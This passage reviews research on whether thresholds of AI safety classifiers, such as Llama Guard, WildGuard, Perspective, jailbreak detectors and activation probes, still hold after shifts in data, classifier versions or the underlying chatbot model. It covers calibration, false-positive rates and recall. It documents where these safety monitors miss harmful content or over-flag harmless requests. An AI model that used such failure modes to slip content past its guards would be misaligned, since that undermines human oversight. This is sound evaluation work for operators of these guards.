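For threshold transfer, the variation between benchmarks matters more than the averages. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.4 per cent on SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of plainly harmful requests, and 33.8 per cent on OpenAI's moderation data. Llama Guard's was 9.0 per cent on OpenAI's data and 68.1 per cent on the harmful requests in HarmBench. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a guard is "well calibrated" unless it names the data.

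Liu and colleagues attribute the miscalibration mainly to overconfidence. On one benchmark, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90 and 100 per cent. When nearly every prediction has a confidence close to 100 per cent, expected calibration error (ECE) is close to the error rate, so it rises as accuracy falls. Some of the errors may also be disagreements about definitions, because the guards and the benchmarks follow different lists of forbidden content. A guard trained on one policy and scored against another can look miscalibrated even on text like its training data.

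Overconfidence can't explain all of the calibration error, though. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent and an ECE of 34.9 per cent. That F1 means at most 13.4 per cent of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures are right, at least 21.5 points of the ECE must come from verdicts that were correct more often than their confidence implied.

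The data can also change when the operator replaces the chatbot the guard monitors. Liu and colleagues split one set of replies by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8 per cent on Qwen's replies and 39.4 per cent on Zephyr's. Two other guards had an F1 of exactly 100 per cent on Qwen's replies, which suggests that the groups were small and the individual figures are unreliable.

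Users' prompts can also shift the scores for replies. When Liu and colleagues replaced the replies with a blank space, the average probability of "safe" from Llama Guard 3 was 62.9 per cent after safe prompts and 16.4 per cent after unsafe ones. If users began sending worse prompts, a guard like this would probably raise more alarms on the replies even if the chatbot answered as well as before.

None of this evidence includes false-positive rates from both before and after a move to a new setting. High ECE is a direct problem for cost-based thresholds, but a threshold can keep false positives under a cap even when scores are badly calibrated.

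### What temperature scaling and contextual calibration changed

Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous, and applied it to every other benchmark, so the correction had to transfer to new data. When the guards classified replies, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of eight of the nine by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It raised the average ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine, from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent.

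The average results on prompts look stronger than they would without XSTest. Llama Guard's ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5 to 9.4 per cent, which accounts for most of the fall in its average. Without XSTest, average ECE fell by less than a point for three guards and rose by up to a point for the other three. A temperature chosen on one set of prompts therefore barely changed ECE on the others. It also left every verdict unchanged at the 0.5 threshold.

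Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. Dividing each item's two probabilities by those for the blank input, and rescaling them to add up to 1, removes this preference. In odds, with $p$ the original score and $p_0$ the score of the blank:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

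The corrected score $p'$ is above 0.5 exactly when the original score $p$ is above the blank's score $p_0$. Keeping a threshold of 0.5 after contextual calibration is therefore the same as using $p_0$ as the threshold on the original scale.

The method was erratic because it set each classifier's effective threshold to the probability of harm that the classifier gave a blank prompt. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5 per cent chance of being safe, so its threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.005. Its expected calibration error (ECE) then dropped to 0.2 per cent on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1 per cent on HarmBench, where the prompts are harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 per cent on OpenAI's moderation data, which also contains harmless text. Aegis Guard Defensive gave the blank prompt only a 29.4 per cent chance of being safe, so its threshold rose to about 0.71.

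Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards, but on replies it rose for seven of the nine. MD-Judge's average ECE on replies rose from 11.4 to 33.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues think a blank reply is a poor guide to the guard's bias when the input also contains a long conversation.

They also tried batch calibration, which replaces the blank with the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled items from the new data. It made the average ECE worse for all six guards on prompts. The effective threshold becomes the batch's own average score, so the method cannot distinguish a biased guard from a high base rate. When nearly everything in a batch is harmful, the average is correctly high, and the correction pushes harmful items below the threshold. On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised the ECE of Aegis Guard Defensive from 9.7 to 43.0 per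 cent.

### Scores that pile up at 0 and 1

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two newer models, Jev and Laya, which read plain-language instructions and return a choice, a probability or a score without generating text. On five moderation benchmarks, different from those in the earlier studies, Jev's confidence was useful in several settings for deciding which posts to send to human reviewers, but it was not consistently calibrated.

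Mazzoni and Failla also added past moderation decisions to the instructions. With Laya, this often changed the share of posts flagged without better separating harmful posts from harmless ones. A platform that adds its latest decisions to such a model's instructions could therefore shift the operating point without changing the threshold or the model.

A further problem appears in guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, with Na's own ResponseGuard, which computes a score in a single pass. Both handle images as well as text. On a standard set of labelled replies, their F1 scores were nearly the same, at 76.6 per cent for GuardReasoner-VL and 77.3 per cent for ResponseGuard.

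The scores from ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard had very different distributions. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 per cent, and rescaling with a single temperature lowered this to 1.5 per cent. That is far better than the 2024 averages, but it comes from one family of benchmarks, and Na trained the guard on data released alongside them. In contrast, 99.8 per cent of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When Na capped that guard's false-positive rate at 1 per cent, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

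For example, suppose a guard flags 10 per cent of harmless replies. It gives every flagged reply, harmful or not, a score of exactly 1 and every other reply a score of 0. Moving the threshold between 0 and 1 would change nothing. To reduce the false-positive rate to 1 per cent, the operator would have to discard nine in ten alarms at random, which would also cut recall to a tenth of its original value. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because replies with equal scores would still have equal scores afterwards.

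Another possible remedy, running the guard several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score, would add few intermediate values for this guard. When Na repeated the reasoning, two runs disagreed on only 2.5 per cent of text items and 7.8 per cent of items with images. An operator who moves such a guard to a setting with more false alarms can barely adjust its threshold to reduce them.

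ResponseGuard's threshold can be adjusted, but it produces many false alarms when the software checks a reply after every sentence instead of once at the end. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0 per cent of harmful replies and 28.5 per cent of harmless ones. Each sentence is another chance to cross the threshold. If every check had an independent 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, a reply of ten sentences would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one. A threshold chosen on finished replies can therefore exceed its false-positive cap in a live conversation, even if the replies are of the same kind.

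### A 5 per cent budget on real users' prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a cap on false positives still holds on new data. They studied five detectors of prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Four, including one called MTK, use signals from inside the chatbot as it processes the prompt. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unpredictable the text is.

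To cap the false-positive rate at 5 per cent, they set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5 per cent on other Dolly prompts. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed to a chatbot. The columns show which chatbot was used in each test.

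| False-positive rate on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

At a million harmless prompts a day, MTK's false-alarm rates of 11.6 to 27.2 per cent would mean 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms a day instead of the planned 50,000. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chatbot had false-alarm rates above 5 per cent.

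Two hundred prompts is a small sample for setting a threshold, since only about ten of them lie above it. Even if ToxicChat prompts scored exactly like Dolly prompts, the true false-positive rate would vary between samples of 200 with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Measuring the rate on 500 prompts adds about one point of noise. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a rate above roughly 9 per cent only once in 20 tests. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table exceed that, including all four of MTK's, and most remain too high to attribute to chance after a correction for the number of comparisons.

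They also reset MTK's threshold using ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one. The false-positive rates were lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt affected the results independently of sample size. A small sample would be a much bigger problem with a cap of 1 per cent, because the threshold would then depend on the two highest-scoring prompts out of 200.

Part of MTK's result may come from the Dolly prompts in its reference set. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, and 300 of the 800 harmless ones come from Dolly. The linear probe was trained on the same 1,600. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact overlaps, but Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low for ToxicChat. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts, and its rate still rose to between 12.2 and 17.4 per cent, so the reference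 set cannot be the whole explanation.

The labels are also uncertain, especially for WildChat, where an automatic process decided which prompts were harmless, so some of the apparent false alarms there could be correct. Removing prompts with obvious signs of an attempt to bypass safeguards changed the results little, though subtler attempts may remain.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, MTK's false-positive rate on separate ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. Detection was also lower, falling on Llama-2 from an average of 96.5 to 57.0 per cent. Thresholds carried over imperfectly between ToxicChat and WildChat, but better than from Dolly to either. A sample of real traffic from elsewhere therefore seems a safer starting point for an operator than a curated set of instructions.

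### Harmless requests about harmful topics

People investigating malware for an employer and people planning to spread it may word their requests in much the same way. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether a threshold from an easy data set can separate such requests. The classifiers were probes, small formulas that turn a language model's internal activations into a score.

Schwarz built one probe for each of five language models, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Schwarz set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the scores for another 100 harmful requests, to target a recall of 95 per cent. On further harmful requests of this broad kind, recall was between 94.4 and 97.8 per cent. The false-positive rate on harmless XSTest prompts was at most 1.2 per cent.

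The new data consisted of 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

| Language model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, pairs | Recall, pairs | False-positive rate, XSTest | False-positive rate, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 0% | 98.6% |
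| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 0.4% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 0% | 68.6% |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests, but they also flagged most of the harmless ones. An operator who tracked only recall would therefore think the thresholds had carried over well. On three more sets, with 380 pairs in total, false-positive rates ranged from 46.5 to 100 per cent.

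The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. But scores differed so widely between topics that a harmless request on one topic often scored above a harmful request on another, so no single threshold worked well. Schwarz measured how much a new threshold could help by choosing one on some pairs and testing it on others. For the Llama probe, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate fell from 49.3 to 32.9 per cent. Across all five probes, this average was still between 22.9 and 32.9 per cent with a new threshold, compared with less than 4 per cent on the broad data. Moving the threshold recovers only some of the loss because the probes also rank harmful requests above harmless ones less reliably than they did on the broad data.

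The broad data were probably too easy. A simple classifier that used only the words in a request, and no language model, had an AUROC of 0.976 on the broad data and 0.535 on the pairs. AdvBench and Alpaca differ so much in topic and vocabulary that a classifier can separate them without learning what makes a request harmful.

The training method determined which kind of error appeared. Schwarz trained three other types of probe on the same broad data and set their thresholds by the same rule. On the matched pairs, their false-positive rates were only 0 to 21.4 per cent, but their recall fell to between 20.0 and 67.1 per cent. All the probes had seemed to work on the broad data, but moving to the pairs caused one type to over-detect and the others to under-detect.

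The language models' activations did contain enough information to tell the requests apart. For three of the five models, probes trained on some of the pairs and tested on others had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. A larger and more varied set of reference requests also helped. Two other methods, whose thresholds were set on 595 harmful requests from that set, caught 87.1 to 97.1 per cent of the harmful requests in the pairs and flagged 12.9 to 25.7 per cent of the harmless ones. This was much better than the original probes, but false alarms were still far more common than in the reference set, where the same thresholds had flagged only one of 479 harmless requests.

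The samples are small, and one person decided which requests were harmful. The Llama probe raised 69 false alarms out of 70, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 92.3 to 100 per cent for the false-positive rate, so sampling error cannot explain the threshold's failure. Another language model's labels matched 94.2 per cent of the originals across all the pairs, and leaving out the disputed pairs barely changed the AUROC. This automated check was not a second human opinion, though, and a disagreement over what counts as legitimate work would directly change the false-positive rate.

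### When the threshold and the ranking both fail

A study of images with text clearly shows the distinction from the earlier bell-curve example between scores that all move together and scores that overlap more. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models that process both images and text. Harm can depend on the combination of the two, as when a user asks how to serve the food in a photograph and the food is spoiled.

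Each probe was trained on one of two benchmarks, VSCBench or MSSBench, and its threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores for harmless examples from that benchmark. The probe and threshold were then tested on the other benchmark, using each benchmark's own labels. Four probes per model gave eight tests in each direction.

When Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold set on MSSBench to VSCBench, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 5 per cent to between 55.0 and 79.5 per cent. In the opposite direction, it was between 1.7 and 13.6 per cent. Resetting the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless scores in the new data brought every rate to between 4.2 and 5.1 per cent. This was almost guaranteed, because they measured the rate on the same items they had used to reset the threshold.

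The reset did not restore recall, which averaged only 6.4 to 14.4 per cent across each model's four probes. Flagging 5 per cent of items at random would give 5 per cent recall. Even with the best threshold chosen using the test labels, average recall was no higher than 14.8 per cent. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 means no ability to rank. The move from VSCBench to MSSBench is the more dangerous of the two for an operator who checks only false positives, because those rates looked tolerable even though the probes had largely lost their ability to rank harmful items above harmless ones.

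For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report recall of 34.4 to 88.9 per cent for probes trained on the new benchmark. The upper end matches their results when the same photographs appeared in training and testing. On MSSBench, where no photograph changes its label, 58.5 per cent of the test items reused a training photograph, and image file size alone was enough to recover every label. When Zhang and colleagues kept the training and test photographs separate, recall on the two benchmarks was between 29.9 and 41.3 per cent. The transferred probes still do much worse, but the fall is smaller than the original range implies.

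Other benchmarks had similar shortcuts. Colour statistics alone perfectly separated harmful from harmless items in one of them (AUROC 1.0). A classifier that relies on such a pattern will fail on new data because it never learned to detect harm. In that case, poor transfer is more a sign of a flawed original test than of a problem with the new setting.

The meaning of hateful and harmful memes can also depend on the picture and caption together. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one of four labelled meme collections and tested them on all four. MuPHI contains artificial memes whose image and caption are each harmless on their own. Facebook Hateful Memes covers hate speech, Harm-C covers the COVID-19 pandemic and Harm-P covers politics. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless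 items. ProCap and RGCL are existing methods for detecting harmful memes, and the last column gives results for a general image-and-text model that Saha and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels.

| Training data | ProCap: same data, average of others | RGCL: same data, average of others | Fine-tuned model: same data, average of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 89.6, 41.8 | 90.2, 37.7 | 91.6, 59.6 |
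| Facebook Hateful Memes | 61.2, 41.3 | 58.8, 31.7 | 62.1, 64.2 |
| Harm-C | 80.8, 46.2 | 76.2, 42.6 | 76.9, 62.7 |
| Harm-P | 88.1, 55.3 | 89.5, 39.4 | 64.2, 62.6 |

The two specialised methods lost between 20 and 53 points. ProCap scored 80.8 on Harm-C but only 47.3 on Facebook Hateful Memes and 49.8 on Harm-P. The fine-tuned model held up better. When trained on Facebook Hateful Memes, it averaged slightly higher on the other collections than on that one, partly because it scored only 62.1 there. Saha and colleagues cite earlier work that found inconsistent labels in that collection.

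These results cannot show whether the thresholds or the rankings failed. A program that gave every meme the same label would have a macro-F1 of 33 on an evenly split test set. A score in the thirties could therefore mean that almost all the memes fell on one side of the threshold, which moving the threshold could fix, or that the classifier could no longer rank them. Distinguishing the two would require the AUROC, or the recall and false-positive rate at several thresholds.

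Saha and colleagues also trained models with rewards for explaining how the image and caption combine. When the training data came from MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, this raised macro-F1 on unfamiliar collections by an average of 2.5 points over fine-tuning on labels alone. When the training data came from Facebook Hateful Memes, it made seven of nine transfers worse. The 2.5-point gain is small compared with the 32 points the fine-tuned model lost when it was trained on MuPHI and tested on the other collections.

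### Artificial base rates and chosen shifts

Benchmark builders decide how many harmful items to include. Schwarz's pairs are half harmful by design, and MuPHI is 40 per cent harmful. ModerationBench contains real posts from the social network Bluesky, but 30 per cent of them are unsafe after Mazzoni and Failla cleaned the data. That is far above the 0.9 per cent of random Wikipedia comments that are attacks.

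Precision, F1 and calibration results from such data do not carry over to a real platform. On Schwarz's 70 pairs, the Qwen 2.5 32B probe raised 66 correct alarms and 48 false ones, a precision of 58 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 1.4 per cent.

Recall and the false-positive rate avoid this problem, but they depend on which harmful and harmless items the experimenter chose. Switching benchmarks usually changes the topics, writers, raters and definition of harm all at once, so a fall in performance shows that the threshold did not transfer, but not which change was responsible. Schwarz's pairs come closer to isolating a cause because the topic and form stay similar, but Schwarz selected them to be difficult.

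The effect of these difficult cases on the overall false-positive rate depends on how common they are. Suppose the Llama probe flags 98.6 per cent of harmless requests that resemble those in the pairs and none of the others. If one harmless request in 100 is difficult, the overall false-positive rate is about 1 per cent. At a security company where half of the harmless requests are about attacks and malicious software, it is about 49 per cent. The experiment measures the 98.6 per cent, but an operator can find out how common difficult requests are only by sampling its own traffic.

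## The same threshold after the classifier changes

An operator can keep the same platform, users and threshold and still get different alarms if the supplier replaces the classifier. This change is easier to study than a move to new data, because researchers can score the same text with both versions and attribute any difference to the classifier. But they need human labels to tell whether the new alarms are more accurate than the old ones.

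### The same sentences, scored again

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, which researchers use to test how readily language models produce toxic text. Its creators scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and took 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They split each sentence into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

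At a threshold of 0.5, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues put the net fall in toxic prompts at 49 per cent, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46 per cent. Whole sentences moved as follows:

| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
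| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A researcher using a threshold of 0.5 would now count half as many toxic sentences as in 2020, and one using 0.75 would count about a fifth as many.

The fall would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic. High scores are rare in web text, so the creators had to search a very large number of harmless sentences to find 25,000 that scored above 0.75. Some were included only because the 2020 version had overrated them, and almost any later version would score those lower. For example, a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, and one of these went from 0.11 to 0.89.

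These examples look like corrected mistakes, but they are the most extreme cases. Nobody labelled the other 10,000 or so prompts whose scores crossed the threshold, and some of those may be toxic prompts that the newer version misses.

Perspective's scores for some other attributes changed more than its toxicity scores did. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the smallest average distance that the old scores would have to move to match the new distribution, and found 0.097 for toxicity and 0.189 for threats. A site with a threshold on the threat score may therefore have seen a bigger change in its alarms than one with a threshold on toxicity.

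### Rankings built from scores of different dates

HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had each of its 37 models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts five times, and reported the fraction of each model's continuations that Perspective classified as toxic. Its maintainers kept adding models but left the earlier models' scores unchanged. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the continuations in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old.

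The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (1st is the least toxic) as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its toxic fraction stayed at 0.101. Many models had nearly equal scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The least toxic models hardly moved. The models most recently added to HELM kept their scores, as expected if Perspective had not changed since HELM scored them.

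The same problem affects research on making language models less toxic. One measure takes the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations of a prompt and averages it over all prompts. Re-scoring the same text lowered this figure from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent for UDDIA, a method published only months earlier. If researchers compare fresh scores for a new method with another method's published scores, they may credit the new method with an improvement that came from Perspective's update.

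Re-scoring only part of the data causes a different error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the continuations but kept the published prompt scores, models looked less toxic than when they re-scored both. This is probably because the "toxic" group still contained thousands of prompts that the newer version of the classifier scores as harmless, and harmless prompts tend to get harmless continuations.

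Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated text and the date they scored it, and re-score earlier text before comparing methods. For a benchmark like HELM, they suggest re-scoring a fixed control set whenever a new model is added. If the control set's results change, the maintainers should re-score every model.

### A change in the middle of a measurement

Wu and Resnick encountered a change in classifier version while estimating how many comments on news stories were toxic. Each day they gathered widely shared links to political, economic and other hard news, then collected comments on the same stories from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. For each story, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a platform would not seem more toxic just because controversial stories drew more comments there. Their 2022 data covered 15,564 stories, with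 about 4,300 to 5,600 comments a day from each platform.

The human labels were for comments from an earlier month, August 2021. Wu and Resnick selected 1,144 Reddit comments, 1,154 Twitter/X replies and 1,162 YouTube comments, partly by score so that rare high-scoring comments were well represented. Five paid raters in the United States judged each comment using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided the label.

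In May 2022, Perspective began returning much lower scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick treated the old and new versions as two different classifiers. They rescored their labeled comments from August 2021 with the new version to get a second calibration curve for each platform. They could reuse the labels because a comment's label doesn't depend on its score. A comment with a given score was more likely to be toxic under the new version than under the old one, so an operator who kept the old threshold now required a higher probability of toxicity before raising an alarm.

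The curves also differed between platforms. A YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. The same threshold would therefore correspond to a different chance of toxicity on each platform, even if the classifier version didn't change.

Wu and Resnick estimated the toxic share for each week of 2022 by averaging the raw scores and by applying each of the two assumptions from their simulations, a stable calibration curve and stable score distributions. The raw-score estimates were far too high throughout the year and fell abruptly in May. The estimates that assumed stable score distributions also fell sharply. Those that assumed a stable calibration curve rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X.

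Users of all three platforms probably did not become much more polite in the same week that Perspective changed. Wu and Resnick therefore take the smoother estimates as one reason to prefer the stable calibration curve. The smoother estimates are reasonable evidence that recalibration corrected for the version change, but weaker evidence that the curve stayed the same from August 2021 to the end of 2022, because an estimate based on a fixed curve also tends to understate real changes.

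The choice of assumption affected which platform appeared more toxic. Wu and Resnick's main estimates for 2022 were 12.9 per cent toxic comments on YouTube, 9.4 per cent on Twitter/X and 7.8 per cent on Reddit. Towards the end of the year, the estimate for Twitter/X was higher than Reddit's if the calibration curve was assumed to be stable, but lower if the score distributions were assumed to be stable. Sampling error was much smaller than the gap between the two methods, so collecting more comments would not have settled which platform was more toxic.

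The toxicity estimates cover only comments on matched news stories, not each platform as a whole. Wu and Resnick also left out deleted or moderated Reddit comments, which probably lowers Reddit's figure.

### What suppliers try to keep constant

Jigsaw tried to protect its users from this problem by adjusting Perspective's scores with isotonic regression, according to *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020). Jigsaw had not published the full method, but Vidgen and colleagues understood that it was mainly meant to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators as the underlying models changed.

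Even when every version is calibrated to the same reference set, the same threshold can give different recall and false-positive rates on that set. Suppose the set has 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments. An old version scores half the comments 0.85 and the other half 0.15, and both scores are accurate probabilities. At a threshold of 0.8, its recall is 85 per cent and its false-positive rate is 15 per cent. A better version that gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05 is just as well calibrated, but its recall is 95 per cent and its false-positive rate is 5 per cent. A worse version that gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25 could also be perfectly calibrated, but it would never raise an alarm because both scores are below the threshold.

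Alarms can change on other data even if the operating point on the reference set does not. If a new version stops flagging mentions of an Indonesian football club, a general reference set will barely change, but an Indonesian sports forum might get far fewer alarms. The re-scored prompts and the news comments show that users with other data could not rely on Jigsaw's adjustment, but not whether it worked on Jigsaw's own data.

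A change in scores matters most when the counts are small. In Vidgen and colleagues' study of tweets sent to candidates before the 2017 British general election, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two that scored above 0.8. If a new version of the classifier had scored every tweet 0.1 lower, his count of toxic tweets at a threshold of 0.7 would have fallen from ten to two.

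Suppliers have to update their classifiers because language changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded expressions justified retraining Perspective, but object that Jigsaw did it without a public record of changes or a way for users to stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but Pozzobon and colleagues note that it warned it could not announce them all. A moderator may want the latest version, while a researcher comparing this year with last year needs both years scored by the same version. Letting users choose a version would serve both for as long as the supplier keeps the old one running.

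OpenAI warns developers about the same issue in its moderation guide, which a third-party site reproduces. It plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so custom policies that rely on the scores for each category of harm "may need recalibration over time". Developers have to do this themselves, and they need suitable labelled examples to do it. The evaluations in OpenAI's developer information are of limited help because they date from the model's release on 26 September 2024 and don't cover later data sets.

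### When the language model under a guard changes

Updating the language model behind a chatbot can also change how a guard model behaves, even if the guard itself stays the same. A probe that reads the language model's activations then receives different input for the same prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how this affects a fixed threshold.

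They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a later version and ran the same probes on the same prompts with the same thresholds. They counted a threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each calculation over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

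The study tested 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them on a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in all. The threshold was damaged in 11 tests, with false positives at least doubling in ten and falling by more than half in one. The table shows a selection of the tests. "Base" means a model before it was trained to follow instructions, and "chat" means one after that training.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
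|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B chat, one later training step | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |

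In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The ratio of 17.4 differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over the random divisions. If the scores of harmless prompts formed a bell curve of constant width, the curve would have to shift up by about 1.3 standard deviations to produce this increase. AUROC hardly changed because the scores of harmful prompts rose too. When Mistral's chat model went from v0.1 to v0.2, scores fell instead, and the probe missed most harmful prompts.

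A uniform shift in scores did not fully explain the changes in the false-positive rate. The change in the average score of harmless prompts predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73 per cent of 63 measurements from the later tests. When the prediction also included the change in the spread of the scores, the share was 90.5 per cent overall, but 77 per cent among the 22 measurements in which the rate had clearly moved.

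An operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed all 11 damaged thresholds. Shire and Kim applied criteria from earlier work, which treat a probe as out of date if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. None of the 18 tests met these criteria, and the largest change in AUROC was 0.0058. Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts worked much better. Across many layers of the models in the first nine tests, this check flagged 93.6 per cent of damaged thresholds and correctly passed 88.6 per cent of the others.

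The damage occurred in eight of the first nine tests and three of the later nine. Most of the first nine involved turning a base model into a chat model, a much bigger change than a routine update. But Shire and Kim also fed prompts to the models differently in the two groups, so they can't say how much of the difference was due to the kind of update. In two of the three later cases, the update also changed the text around the user's prompt. When Shire and Kim read the activations only at the end of the input, false positives didn't double in either case.

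The number of damaged tests also depends on how damage is defined. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of one half and two after seeing some of the results, and in four of the 11 damaged tests the range of estimates included values below two. When thresholds were set for a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the number of damaged tests fell from 11 to six. Shire and Kim used their own probes and tested only open models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the finding of damage in 11 of 18 tests does not estimate how often commercial guards fail.

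Shire and Kim also retrained one Mistral model on either general instructions or examples of safe behaviour. The safety training moved the false-positive rate much further from its target. On one safety data set, the average error on a logarithmic scale was about 5.5 to 5.8 times as large as with the general instructions. They ran each kind of training only once, but suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. If this holds more widely, a company that gives its chatbot safety training could make its guard's threshold less accurate.

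### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim then reset the threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and finding the score that only 1 per cent of them reached. In all nine of the first tests, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset needed no new labels, because the operator already knew the stored prompts were harmless.

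Recall mostly recovered as well. In seven of the nine tests, it was close to or above its level before the update. The exceptions were the two tests of Mistral's change from base to chat. On the prompts in the table, recall was 39.6 per cent before the update and 35.1 per cent after the reset. On the second set of prompts, it was 71.3 per cent before and 62.6 per cent after. The nine tests don't include the later Mistral update that halved recall. AUROC barely changed in that update, so lowering the threshold would probably recover most of the loss.

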